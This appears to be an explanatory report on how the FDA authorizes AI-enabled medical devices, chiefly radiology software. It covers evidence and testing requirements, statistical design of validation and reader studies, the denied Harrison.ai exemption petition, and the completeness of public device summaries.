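Studies that sort devices by function reach different proportions because they define the functions differently. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorizations and found that quantitative image analysis was the most common use, although its share had fallen recently. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* put 57.5% of 1,357 devices under image and signal interpretation, about nine in ten of them in radiology, and only 5.7% under measurement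 and modeling. A program that outlines an organ and reports its volume could plausibly go in either group.

Lee and Youn could identify the type of imaging for 629 radiology devices. CT was the most common, with 200, followed by ultrasound with 124 and MRI with 109.

### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

Researchers most often attribute radiology's large share to its data. Radiology had digital images in a common format, DICOM, decades before many other specialties had anything similar. Hospitals can store and exchange DICOM images from different manufacturers' scanners, which made it easier for developers to assemble large training sets. Finding something on an image is also a well-defined task that suits deep learning.

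This explanation is plausible, but neither Lee and Youn nor Golshani and Joseph tested it. Lee and Youn note that AI for pathology grew after laboratories digitized their slides, and that AI for polyp detection followed investment in labeled colonoscopy videos. Cardiology fits the theory less well. It has large archives of labeled electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and algorithms have matched cardiologists at reading them in benchmark studies. Yet the cardiovascular share of AI devices fell from 18.9% in 2016–2019 to 7.8% in 2023–2025, which suggests that good data, though perhaps necessary, is not enough.

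There is more direct evidence that radiology's supply of predicates helps explain its share. Only 1.5% of radiology devices used the De Novo or premarket approval route, compared with 11.2% of devices in other specialties, and the difference remained after Alshahrani adjusted for period. Radiology's first AI device, a mammography program called ImageChecker, dates from 1998, so later companies had more products to compare theirs with.

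Once the FDA creates a new device category, more devices often follow, which also adds to the count. The 2018 De Novo decision on stroke triage software created the QAS code, and 27 groups of companies have since obtained 85 clearances under it. Of the 19 De Novo grants on the list from before 2023, 16 had at least one later clearance under the same code. This happens outside radiology too. A 2021 grant for polyp detection has been followed by 19 clearances.

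Still, new AI categories explain only a small part of radiology's lead. Across all specialties, 181 clearances followed a De Novo grant under the same code. The QIH code, which did not originate in any De Novo grant on the list, has 305 entries alone. Most radiology AI entered through broad categories for scanners and image processing, where a company can usually cite an existing device as its predicate instead of filing a De Novo request for each new use of AI.

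Scanner manufacturers account for much of the rise in radiology's share to its 2020–2022 peak. From 2016–2019 to 2020–2022, imaging equipment grew from 14.2% to 29.6% of all authorizations, a gain of 15.4 percentage points, while radiology as a whole gained 23.6 points. If these machines all fall under the radiology panel, as their product codes suggest, they supplied about two-thirds of radiology's gain. Some of that growth could reflect manufacturers mentioning AI more often in their summaries, which would make the FDA more likely to list their scanners.

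These companies already had products to update and customers who used them. The FDA may also require less clinical evidence from them. According to *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the FDA does not expect a clinical study for every possible task of general-purpose imaging equipment and may accept measurements of image quality instead of clinical testing.

In January 2020 the FDA also moved several kinds of detection software, including programs for mammograms, chest X-rays and dental X-rays, from class III to class II. Their makers could then use the less demanding 510(k) route instead of premarket approval. The FDA's list includes at least nine devices under the code for this software (MYN) that obtained 510(k) clearance between March and September 2025, seven of them dental products. But this group is small compared with the scanners and image-processing software,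 so the change probably explains why certain products exist more than why radiology leads overall.

Payment is the weakest explanation for the recent growth. It did matter earlier, as *Recent Advances in Medical Image Classification* (2025) links the spread of computer-aided mammography to Medicare's decision to pay for it in 2002. But radiology had only 15 AI authorizations by the end of 2015, so more than a decade of payment for mammography software did not produce many new devices. Most of the growth came later, mostly without payment for individual products. As of mid-2024, Medicare had assigned payment for only about ten AI devices, according to trade reporting cited by IntuitionLabs. Hospitals may still buy AI to save time, or get it as part of a new scanner.

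### Why the counts do not measure use or benefit

Each entry on the list is one authorization, so when a company gets clearance for a new version of a product, the FDA adds another entry. Alshahrani grouped the 1,614 entries by company and product name and estimated that they represent 1,195 devices. Aidoc, which makes triage software, had 35 entries for six product names. Counting each device once lowers radiology's share slightly, to 73.5%.

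A single entry can also cover several products. One Samsung clearance from July 2025 names ten ultrasound systems. Apple's hypertension notification feature, which runs on watches that people wear at home, adds one to the cardiovascular total, the same as a program that a handful of hospitals might use.

The FDA's list gives each device's date, submission number, name, company, panel and product code. It doesn't include sales, how many hospitals use a device or how often clinicians follow its advice. A company can obtain clearance and never sell the product, and a hospital can buy a scanner without turning on its AI features. Radiology accounts for 76% of authorizations, but its share of actual use could be much higher or lower.

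The number of authorizations is also a poor measure of benefit. Lunde examined 1,357 devices and found only three with studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

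## What must a maker prove before clearance?

To get clearance for software that finds or diagnoses disease on images, a company must show that the software is accurate. For many products, it must also show that clinicians read images better with the software than without it. It does not normally have to show that patients end up healthier.

### Three questions about the same software

Suppose a company writes a program to find bleeding on head scans. Its evidence could address three questions:

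- **Analytical validation:** does the software process its input correctly and consistently? The company might check that the program can read files from every scanner it supports and gives the same answer for the same scan.
- **Clinical validation:** does the output match the truth in the patients the software is for? The company might compare the program's answers with those of expert radiologists.
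- **Clinical benefit:** do patients fare better when hospitals use it? The company might compare deaths and disability with and without the program.

Evidence that answers one question may not answer the next. The program could outline every bright patch on a scan to the nearest pixel and still mistake calcium deposits for blood. It could also find nearly every bleed without helping any patients, if radiologists at that hospital already open every emergency scan within minutes.

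The first two terms appear in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. The forum also expects a "valid clinical association", meaning good evidence that the output is related to the condition. This is well established for blood on a CT scan, but a company that scored depression from people's voices would have to demonstrate it. The forum's definition of clinical validation mentions a positive effect on health, but it counts a diagnosis as a relevant outcome, so a company can meet the definition with evidence of accuracy.

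The FDA issued this framework as its own guidance in December 2017. It withdrew the guidance on January 7, 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The guidance was advice, so withdrawing it did not change the legal requirements. McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, wrote that the withdrawal seemed to fit the agency's recent relaxation of digital health regulation.

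Few 510(k)s for devices of any kind have had to include clinical data. UpDoc's maker, for instance, did no clinical testing of its insulin app. PharmaLex's *FDA clarifies use of clinical data in premarket notification submissions* says the FDA needs such data when other tests cannot establish equivalence or when special controls require them. FDA Law Blog's *When Should a 510(k) Include Clinical Data?* reports that companies and the agency often disagree about whether a device needs them. The FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification* (2023) is meant to make these decisions more predictable, but it was still a draft in early 2026.

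Software that flags, marks or diagnoses disease on images faces firmer requirements, because its special controls include accuracy tests. A company can usually run these tests on stored scans, without recruiting patients.

### Designing the test

Two FDA documents describe a good test. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is final guidance on detection software for radiology, and *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft that covers all AI devices. mlHealth 360's test of Scaida, the triage tool for brain bleeds, shows how one cleared product compares with that description.

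The company collects cases that represent the patients named in the intended use by age, sex, race, severity of disease and type of scanner. One hospital's patients and machines are seldom typical, so the FDA suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites. Scaida's scans came from three US institutions. A company that tests on foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States.

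The test cases also have to be new to the software, since a model can do well on images from its training by memorizing them. The draft recommends that test data come from sites that weren't used in development, and that the company keep the data away from its developers. These steps don't catch every error. If all the melanoma photographs in both the training and test sets include a ruler, the software can learn to recognize rulers instead of melanoma and still pass.

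Test sets are hard to assemble, so companies like to reuse them for the next version of a product. But developers who see the scores may adjust the software until it does well on those particular cases. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA discourages reuse after any retraining. If a company wants to reuse cases anyway, the FDA advises it to draw them at random from a growing pool, limit how often it uses each one, put a "firewall" between the data and the developers, and report results separately for old and new cases. If the software does much better on the old cases, the developers have probably tuned it to them.

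Every case needs a reference standard, which might be a biopsy, a laboratory test, a later scan or, as for Scaida, the judgment of a panel. Experts disagree, so a company that uses a panel should report the members' qualifications, how much their answers varied and how it settled disagreements. The panel should not see the software's output, because a disagreement with the software could then lead to a change in the reference answer, as it could in DentalMonitoring's study.

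Not knowing every patient's true diagnosis can also skew a study's results. If only patients with a suspicious scan get a biopsy, the study leaves out the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

Before the test, the company should write down its statistical plan and the result that will count as success, and give a clinical reason for that choice. Otherwise it could try several measures and report the most flattering one. The FDA also wants the company to judge success by the confidence interval and not just by the estimate. mlHealth 360 did so for Scaida, with a target of 0.80. It chose the target itself because the triage regulation sets no minimum accuracy.

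A company can also inflate its results by leaving out difficult cases. Some software rejects images if their quality is too poor for analysis. Suppose 100 patients have a skin disease, and the software rejects 10 of their photographs and catches the disease in 81 of the other 90. The company could report a sensitivity of 90%. If it counted the rejected photographs as misses, as the draft recommends for a worst-case check, sensitivity would be 81%.

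### How many patients are enough?

If software catches 90 of 100 bleeds, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 100 patients would probably give a slightly different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. Here *p* is the measured share, *n* is the number of ill patients and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

center = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

margin = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

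With p = 0.9 and n = 100, the center is 0.885 and the margin is 0.060, so the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. The center falls below 90% because sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, which leaves more room for the true figure to be lower than to be much higher. Larger samples narrow the interval, but slowly:

| Ill patients tested | Caught by the software | Measured sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
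| 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 90% | 87% to 93% |

Testing four times as many patients makes the interval about half as wide. But a company that treated 400 images from 100 people as 400 independent cases would get an interval that is too narrow, because images from the same person aren't independent.

The same formula reproduces Scaida's published intervals. By that formula, two more missed bleeds would have put the lower end of the sensitivity interval below 0.80, and the company would have missed its target. Two more false alarms would have done the same for specificity.

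Small samples are a particular problem for subgroups. The draft recommends separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment, among other things, because a device can perform well overall but poorly in one subgroup. Suppose the software catches 76 of 80 bleeds on one brand of scanner and 14 of 20 on another. It catches 90% of bleeds overall, but only 70% on the second brand.

The special controls require an estimate for each important group, but the FDA does not expect the group to be large enough for a statistically conclusive result unless the company makes a specific claim about it. A company could therefore report that its device detected 18 of 20 cases in a subgroup, even though the true sensitivity there might be as low as 70%.

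### The same accuracy in different patients

The share of positive results that are right, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is:

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies this to a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | Half are ill | 2% are ill |
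|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 20 |
| Ill patients flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 450 ÷ 500 = 90% | 18 ÷ 116 = about 16% |

A negative result is very reliable in the second group, since 882 of the 884 patients without a flag are healthy. But 98% of the group were healthy to begin with, so a negative result adds little information.

Companies often test on a group with an unusually high share of ill patients, which the FDA calls enrichment. Without enrichment, a company would need about 5,000 cases to find 100 patients with a disease that affects 2% of them. The FDA accepts enrichment for detection software but warns that it distorts predictive values.

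In Scaida's enriched test, around 93% of the alerts were right. If only 2% of a hospital's head scans showed a bleed, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 14% of the alerts would be right. A hospital therefore needs to know how common bleeds are in its own scans before it can predict how many false alarms its radiologists will get.

### What the special controls require

Four FDA regulations cover the main types of computer-aided radiology software. All are in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

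| Section | Type of software | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 892.2060 | Diagnosis of lesions that may be cancer | Readers perform better with the software; standalone test results |
| 892.2070 | Detection | Readers perform better with the software; its standalone performance |
| 892.2080 | Triage | Effective triage, such as a shorter time to review; standalone test results |
| 892.2090 | Detection and diagnosis | Readers detect or diagnose better with the software; standalone test results, including how accurately it locates findings |

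A standalone test measures the software's output without a clinician. Makers of triage software can rely mainly on such a test because the radiologist still reads every scan in the usual way. If Scaida misses a bleed, the scan stays in the regular queue, though the radiologist may read it a little later than before because flagged scans have moved ahead of it.

The company has to show that the software flags the right scans quickly enough to help. It can measure accuracy on stored scans and how quickly each alert arrives, without involving a radiologist. This is weaker evidence than a study of actual reading times, because an alert that arrives in two minutes saves no time if nobody looks at it for an hour, and every false alarm delays the reading of someone else's scan.

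A company that makes detection or diagnosis software for radiologists has to test the radiologists and the software together, because the software's accuracy alone does not show whether it helps. A mark on normal tissue in a mammogram could lead a radiologist to call back a healthy woman, and the absence of a mark could lead them to dismiss a real cancer. Good radiologists may ignore the false marks and benefit from the rest, or they may come to rely on the software too much.

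That usually means a reader study, in which clinicians read images with and without the software. The FDA describes reader studies as the typical main test for imaging software that aids clinical decisions. The regulations leave some flexibility in the type of study. For detection software, the eCFR lists standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons and reader studies "as applicable", but the company must still show that readers improve. The eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires the same improvement for diagnosis software without listing types of study.

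The combined category has the most detailed requirements. Readers in the study must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience, so a company cannot test only breast-imaging specialists if it plans to sell to general radiologists. The test cases must represent typical patients, and the company may add extra cases only to get enough from important groups. This category includes Therapixel's mammography program MammoScreen 2.0, which the FDA (2021) cleared in November of that year.

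### How a reader study works

Suppose a company wants to test software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. It recruits five radiologists and collects 200 mammograms. Each radiologist reads all 200 twice, once with the software and once without. Researchers call this a fully crossed multiple-reader, multiple-case study. This design gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, because the company can compare each radiologist's two readings of the same mammogram.

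In a crossover design, the radiologists read half the mammograms with the software in the first session and the other half without it. In the second session, they switch which half they read with the software. If they are more tired in one session, the fatigue affects their readings with and without the software equally. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that the radiologists forget the images.

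A quicker study design suits software that clinicians consult only after reading an image themselves. The radiologist records an opinion, sees the software's marks and can then revise it. But radiologists who know that help is coming may be less careful the first time, which would make the software look more useful than it is. They also get extra time with each image, which could account for some of the improvement.

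For each mammogram, the radiologist decides whether to call the patient back and rates how suspicious the image looks, perhaps from 0 to 100. The ratings give an area under the curve (AUC) for each radiologist with and without the software. Invented results might look like this:

| Radiologist | AUC without software | AUC with software | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
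| C | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.824 | 0.866 | 0.042 |

The average gain is 0.042, but different radiologists or different mammograms would have given another figure. The analysis has to allow for both. In simplified form, with R readers and C cases:

variance of the average gain ≈ (variation between readers ÷ R) + (variation between cases ÷ C) + (remaining variation ÷ RC)

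In this example, the software helps radiologist C far more than D. Extra mammograms do not reduce the variance caused by such differences between radiologists, so a company that wanted a more precise answer might do better to recruit more radiologists than to collect more images. The company then uses the variance to calculate a confidence interval for the gain. If the whole interval is above zero, the study supports the claim that readers improve.

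The FDA recommends a measure based on the ROC curve, such as the area under it (AUC), for the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity alongside it. Sensitivity and specificity should come from the radiologists' actual decisions about calling patients back. Software might help radiologists catch more cancers while also leading them to call back many more healthy women, and a single AUC would not show that trade-off. Some studies use versions of the curve that take location into account, so a radiologist gets no credit for calling a mammogram suspicious because of the wrong spot.

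One example is Overjet PARL Assist, dental software that looks for dark areas around the roots of teeth, a possible sign of infection. According to Innolitics, dentists' AUC was 0.048 higher with the software (95% interval 0.030 to 0.066). This means they ranked about 48 more pairs of images correctly out of 1,000, where each pair had one image with a finding and one without. This is good evidence that the software improved readings in the study, but AUC does not measure how many teeth dentists would save.

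Reader studies also differ from ordinary practice. The participants know that their answers will not affect a patient, and if they notice that half the images show cancer, they may look for it more aggressively. Some companies add difficult cases, which can exaggerate the benefit if the software helps most with those. The FDA still encourages such "stress testing" because it allows smaller studies and shows how the software performs in important groups. A trial in working clinics would avoid many of these problems, but for a rare disease it could need very many patients.

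### Binding rules and advice

To get 510(k) clearance, a company must meet the test of substantial equivalence, which Congress wrote into law. Special controls are regulations, so they are binding too. For example, a maker of diagnosis software for suspected cancers must show through reader studies that the software improves readers' performance.

The FDA states in both guidance documents that "should" means it recommends something but does not require it. Companies can use another method if it satisfies the law, so the four-week gap, the firewall and the three US sites are all optional. The 2022 guidance quotes the special controls for detection software in italics to separate them from the agency's recommendations. Reviewers can still ask for more information, and a company that doesn't follow the guidance may have to convince them that its own approach is just as good.

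The 2025 draft has the least formal standing. The FDA (2025) issued it on January 7 of that year, for use with 510(k)s, De Novo requests and premarket approval applications. Besides test design, it recommends that companies submit:

- a statement that the device uses AI, with an explanation of how the AI serves the intended use
- a description of the model detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one
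- an account of where the training and test data came from, and of any differences between them
- evidence that users can understand the output and act on it correctly
- information on cybersecurity and on how the company will monitor performance after sale

It also includes a sample "model card", a short summary of a model's purpose, evidence and limits that companies could give to users.

The FDA's page for the draft is labeled "Not for implementation". MedTech Dive reported that the agency put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, meaning it would publish the document if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had since made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. Even a final version would be nonbinding, so the FDA would need to write a recommendation such as the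 three US sites into a regulation to make it compulsory for a whole category.

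## Should a company with one clearance be allowed to skip review for the next device?

In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let makers of radiology software sell some new products without submitting test results first. A maker would qualify if it already had a clearance for related software and agreed to monitor the new product after sale. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026.

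### The request and its deadline

The consulting firm Rubrum Advising filed the petition for Harrison.ai. The petition covered software for detection, diagnosis, combined detection and diagnosis, and triage, according to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025). Harrison.ai estimated that these products made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list in its announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*.

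A triage clearance would have exempted only later triage products, but a clearance for any of the other three types would have exempted later products of all three. A company with cleared software for marking tooth decay could therefore have skipped FDA review before selling a program that scores breast lesions for cancer.

The special controls would still have applied, including the requirement to show that readers improve. But the maker would have kept the results in its own files, where the FDA might see them during an inspection. In return for skipping review, the maker would have had to monitor performance and sell only to sites that train their users.

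The legal basis was section 510(m)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA exempt a type of class II device if a 510(k) is "not necessary to assure the safety and effectiveness of the device". The FDA can do this on its own initiative, and in early 2026 it was proposing a separate list of exemptions, which the trade group AdvaMed (2026) supported. Anyone else can petition for an exemption. The FDA must then publish a notice, take comments for 60 days and decide within 120 days of the notice.

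Under a second deadline, the law treats a petition as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days of receiving it. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* dates the submission to October 22, so the exemption would have taken effect around April 20 if the agency had not responded.

It seemed possible that the FDA would let a company with one clearance skip review for its next device. Aguilar (2026) noted in *An AI startup floats FDA deregulation, using an obscure backdoor* that the agency's leaders had made big promises about deregulation. Rick Abramson, the new head of the Digital Health Center of Excellence, had also been an executive at a Harrison.ai subsidiary.

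In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the health department proposed ending 510(k) review for many products, including AI and computer-aided detection software. The Biden administration dropped the plan that April. According to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*, officials found that the plan lacked adequate scientific support and that the department had apparently not consulted the FDA. Harrison.ai's version was narrower because it required an earlier clearance and monitoring.

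### Harrison.ai's argument

The case that review was unnecessary rested on four main premises:

1. A company that has obtained one clearance knows how to develop and test this kind of software.
2. That competence carries over to related products, because the special controls for detection, diagnosis and combined software are largely the same.
3. Radiologists will notice if a product starts making mistakes, because they look at the same images.
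4. Monitoring after sale will deal with the problems that remain.

Harrison.ai also pointed out that these devices had few reported adverse events. This and the third premise match factors the FDA considers when it decides on exemptions. The agency asks whether a device type has a significant history of false claims or inherent risks, and whether the characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established. Changes to the device should either be easy for users to detect before anyone is hurt or not materially increase the risk, and they should be unlikely to put the device in a different class.

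The company's other argument was about access. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its response to the denial, Harrison.ai wrote that the United States could have a shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. Its source for both figures is its own petition. It also wrote that radiologists abroad can use software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings. In the United States, Harrison.ai had nine clearances covering 13 findings on chest X-rays and head CTs.

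Other companies described the same gap. Quibim told the FDA that makers must seek "narrow, single-finding clearances" that do not reflect how radiologists work, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

The gap in the number of functions is probably real, but most of the evidence for it comes from companies that would gain from the exemption. A count of functions also doesn't show how well they work. Some functions may be missing from the US versions because testing them would cost too much, and others because the evidence for them was weak.

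The ordinary route allows broader products. In September 2026, DeepHealth received 510(k) clearance for chest X-ray software that marks lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other abnormalities. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes it as reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray products derived from a foundation model. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) identifies it as detection software, one of the types in the petition.

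Even a large gap would not have justified the exemption, because the legal test is whether review is necessary for safety and effectiveness, not how much it costs.

### Who took which side

The FDA received more than 45 comments. Most opposed the petition, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, but Innolitics (2026) analyzed 20 of them and found six in support, eight in support with conditions and six opposed. Innolitics counted the American College of Radiology as an opponent, but in its letter (2026) the college does not ask the FDA to deny the petition. It describes members' worries and recommends ten safeguards in case the FDA grants a modified version.

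The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026), the Coalition for Health AI and a patient group opposed the exemption outright. The software companies were divided. Lunit argued that repeating the 510(k) for every minor update or new type of lesion adds little safety when the maker is experienced. RevealDx urged the FDA to reject the whole petition, even though RevealDx had just obtained a clearance and might have qualified for the exemption.

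### Does one clearance show that the next device will work?

The FDA replied that a clearance is a finding about one device compared with one predicate. It does not certify the maker's methods, and the company might use different methods for its next device. In the denial letter, which Carey quotes, the agency added that a company with a clearance may have no experience with the processes behind the cleared product. This could happen if, for example, it bought the product from another firm.

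RSNA similarly argued that success with mammograms does not show that a company's next model can find lung nodules, because the patients, images and typical errors are all different. Members of the American College of Radiology also worried that companies would file "strategic" applications, getting an easy product cleared just to qualify for the exemption on harder ones.

The FDA's best evidence came from its own files on every 510(k) cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided software. Reviewers had put every one of these submissions on hold, each time partly because of problems with the methods or results of performance testing. Many of the makers already had an authorization for computer-aided software.

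FDA reviewers generally try to settle minor problems by phone or email, so a hold usually means more than a missing form. The finding undermines the first premise because these companies had experience and still did not submit adequate test evidence the first time. It does not show that the products were unsafe, since all of them were eventually cleared and a company might have resolved a hold by explaining its statistics rather than by improving its software.

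Harrison.ai drew the opposite conclusion from the same finding, arguing that if even experienced companies always fall short, the FDA should reconsider what it expects. Carey's account is not enough to tell which reading is right. It would help to know how often a hold led to a new study, a changed product or a narrower claim, and whether experienced makers had less serious problems than newcomers.

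The FDA also rejected the second premise. A test of detection software has to count how often the software misses a suspicious spot and how often it marks normal tissue. Diagnosis software may do no more than score a spot the radiologist has already chosen, so its test has to compare the scores with the true diagnoses. Even if the special controls are similar, a company that can run one of these tests well has not shown that it can run the other.

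A narrower exemption could avoid some of these objections. The American College of Radiology suggested limiting it to companies that already have a clearance for the same type of device, with similar technology and a related kind of imaging. A clearance for detection software for chest CTs could then exempt a company's detection software for abdominal CTs from review, but a clearance for software that reads two-dimensional chest X-rays could not exempt software that reads three-dimensional CTs.

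### Would radiologists notice the errors?

Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would easily detect harmful changes by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA replied that radiologists often don't know whether the software is right when it gives its answer. If a program marks a spot on a screening mammogram, for example, it may take a biopsy to find out whether the spot is cancer.

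Missed cancers are even harder to notice, and RSNA calls such failures "silent". Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year, 50 of whom have cancer, and an update lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The software would then miss ten cancers a year instead of five. The radiologist may find some of the extra five without the software. The clinic couldn't tell the other women's mammograms from normal ones that the software correctly left unmarked, perhaps until the women developed symptoms.

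The small number of adverse event reports is limited evidence that companies can safely skip review. The FDA noted that people do not record errors such as false positives as adverse events (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*). The American College of Radiology explained that a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually just writes their own conclusion in the report. The FDA added that its reviews may be one reason for the small number of recalls and adverse events, in which case that number is little guide to what would happen without review.

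Harrison.ai still cites this kind of record. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a November announcement about software that drafts radiology reports, the company said it had processed more than 16 million studies with no serious incidents reported. That is some evidence against obvious failures, but it cannot show how many findings the software missed.

Premarket review has limits too. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) argues against an exemption by citing a large 2015 study that found no improvement in sensitivity, specificity or the cancer detection rate with older mammography software. But mammography detection software still needed premarket approval at the time, so the example supports asking for better evidence of benefit at least as much as it supports keeping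 the 510(k).

### Can monitoring replace review?

Under the petition, each maker would have judged the risks of its own product and written a monitoring plan to address them. The FDA objected that it would have no way to evaluate the individual plans. Aguilar quotes the agency's conclusion that this was "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health". Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, also reported that the agency believed the law did not allow the exemption.

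Harrison.ai could have answered part of this objection by letting the FDA approve each plan before sale, but monitoring would still have been slow. In the clinic above, six months of screening would include about 25 cancers, of which the software might catch 20. The 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 61% to 91%, so the clinic could not yet rule out that sensitivity was still 90%, and patients would be relying on the weaker version in the meantime.

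Combining data from many hospitals would give an answer sooner. The American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to require makers of exempted devices to take part in an independent national registry. The College has an interest in the idea because it runs such a registry, but the statistical reason is sound.

Its members also asked who would pay for checking AI tools, since radiology practices get no dedicated payment for it. Small practices may have to trust what the maker tells them. Practices would also have less information, because exempted devices would not have public 510(k) summaries. The College proposed replacing these with public model cards and summaries of monitoring results.

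### What the denial leaves open

The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans, which let them make updates that the agency has authorized in advance. It also encouraged them to discuss their ideas with reviewers through Q-submissions. A change plan avoids one problem with the petition because the FDA can examine the planned changes and the tests for them before the product is sold.

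Harrison.ai replied that such plans do not solve its main problem, which is the amount of evidence needed for software that looks for many findings at once. A company that wanted 100 positive cases for each of 100 findings might need up to 10,000 images, or fewer if some images showed several findings. If five radiologists read all 10,000 images both with and without the software, they would do 100,000 readings.

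The company endorsed a commenter's proposal to rely mainly on standalone tests instead of reader studies, because clinicians routinely check what the AI tells them. The American College of Radiology suggested something similar for exempted devices, provided that only people qualified to read the images unaided could use them. Mammography software is a reason for caution, because qualified radiologists used it too and did not become more accurate. A compromise might be to test accuracy for every finding and run reader studies only for those where mistakes would do the most harm.

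Harrison.ai also asked the FDA to track how often makers drop findings or narrow their claims in response to reviewers. The agency tracks withdrawn and rejected applications but, according to the company, does not systematically track these smaller changes. A record of the changes and the reasons for them would help show whether review is keeping weak functions off the market or making good ones too expensive to test.

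## How strong is the evidence on the public record?

Outsiders can look for evidence about an AI device in the FDA's published decision summary, trial registries and medical journals. Researchers who searched these records found that most summaries omit basic facts about how the company tested the device, and that very few published trials measured whether patients did better. The second finding is more solid, because a summary can omit a study that the company carried out and the FDA reviewed.

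### What the summaries contain

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examines which facts appear in the public summary of each of the 691 devices authorized through July 2023.

| Fact | Summaries that gave it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 368 (53.3%) |
| Sample size | 323 (46.7%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24.0%) |
| Number of test sites | 127 (18.4%) |
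| Separate results for patient groups | 60 (8.7%) |
| Demographics of the people tested | 31 (4.5%) |
| Patient outcomes | 3 (0.4%) |

Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 people. Six summaries described randomized trials. The article reports this as 1.6% of the 368 summaries that named a study design, which is 0.9% of all 691 devices.

The article has some inconsistencies, though they don't affect the main result. Its main table puts every device in class II, yet three of them came through premarket approval, the route for class III. The researchers may have used current classes, since the FDA has moved some detection software from class III to class II, but they do not explain the discrepancy. The abstract also gives the number of summaries without a sample size as 385, while the text gives 368, which matches the percentages.

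Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices authorized by August 2024. They separated summaries that do not mention a clinical study from those that state the company did none:

- 505 (55.9%) reported a clinical study
- 218 (24.1%) stated that there was none
- 180 (19.9%) did not mention the subject

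Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning they used existing data such as stored scans. Another 41 were prospective, meaning the company planned the study before collecting the data, and 12 were randomized trials. The summaries for the other 259 did not give the design. The 505 studies therefore range from small tests on old scans to large trials.

*Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) covers how companies described their technology. Six reviewers read the documents for 1,016 devices and found that 55.8% named a technique such as deep learning. Another 28.6% used only general AI terms, and the rest gave no detail about the AI. The article also reports that less than 20% of devices had prospective validation, but it doesn't give an exact count. It gives two different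 cut-off dates, December 2024 and May 2025, so its figures are hard to check.

### Can a language model do the reading?

Reading a thousand summaries by hand takes months, and the results soon go out of date. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to extract the details of company testing from 1,227 summaries.

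The researchers checked the model by comparing its answers with human labels for 130 summaries from an earlier study and 78 that they labeled themselves. The model agreed with the humans on whether the data were prospective 97% of the time in the older set and 90% in the newer one. It agreed on the exact number of test sites 82% of the time in both sets. Two human experts who labeled the same 11 summaries agreed with each other about 91% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from unclear documents.

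The model found prospective data in about 10% of summaries, with little change from 1995 to 2025. Errors matter more for a small share like this one. In the older set, the model found every prospective study but wrongly labeled about 2% of the others as prospective. If it did the same everywhere, the true share would be about 8%. In the newer set, 82% of its "prospective" labels and 94% of its other labels were right, which would put the true share at about 14%:

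0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90 × 0.06 ≈ 0.14

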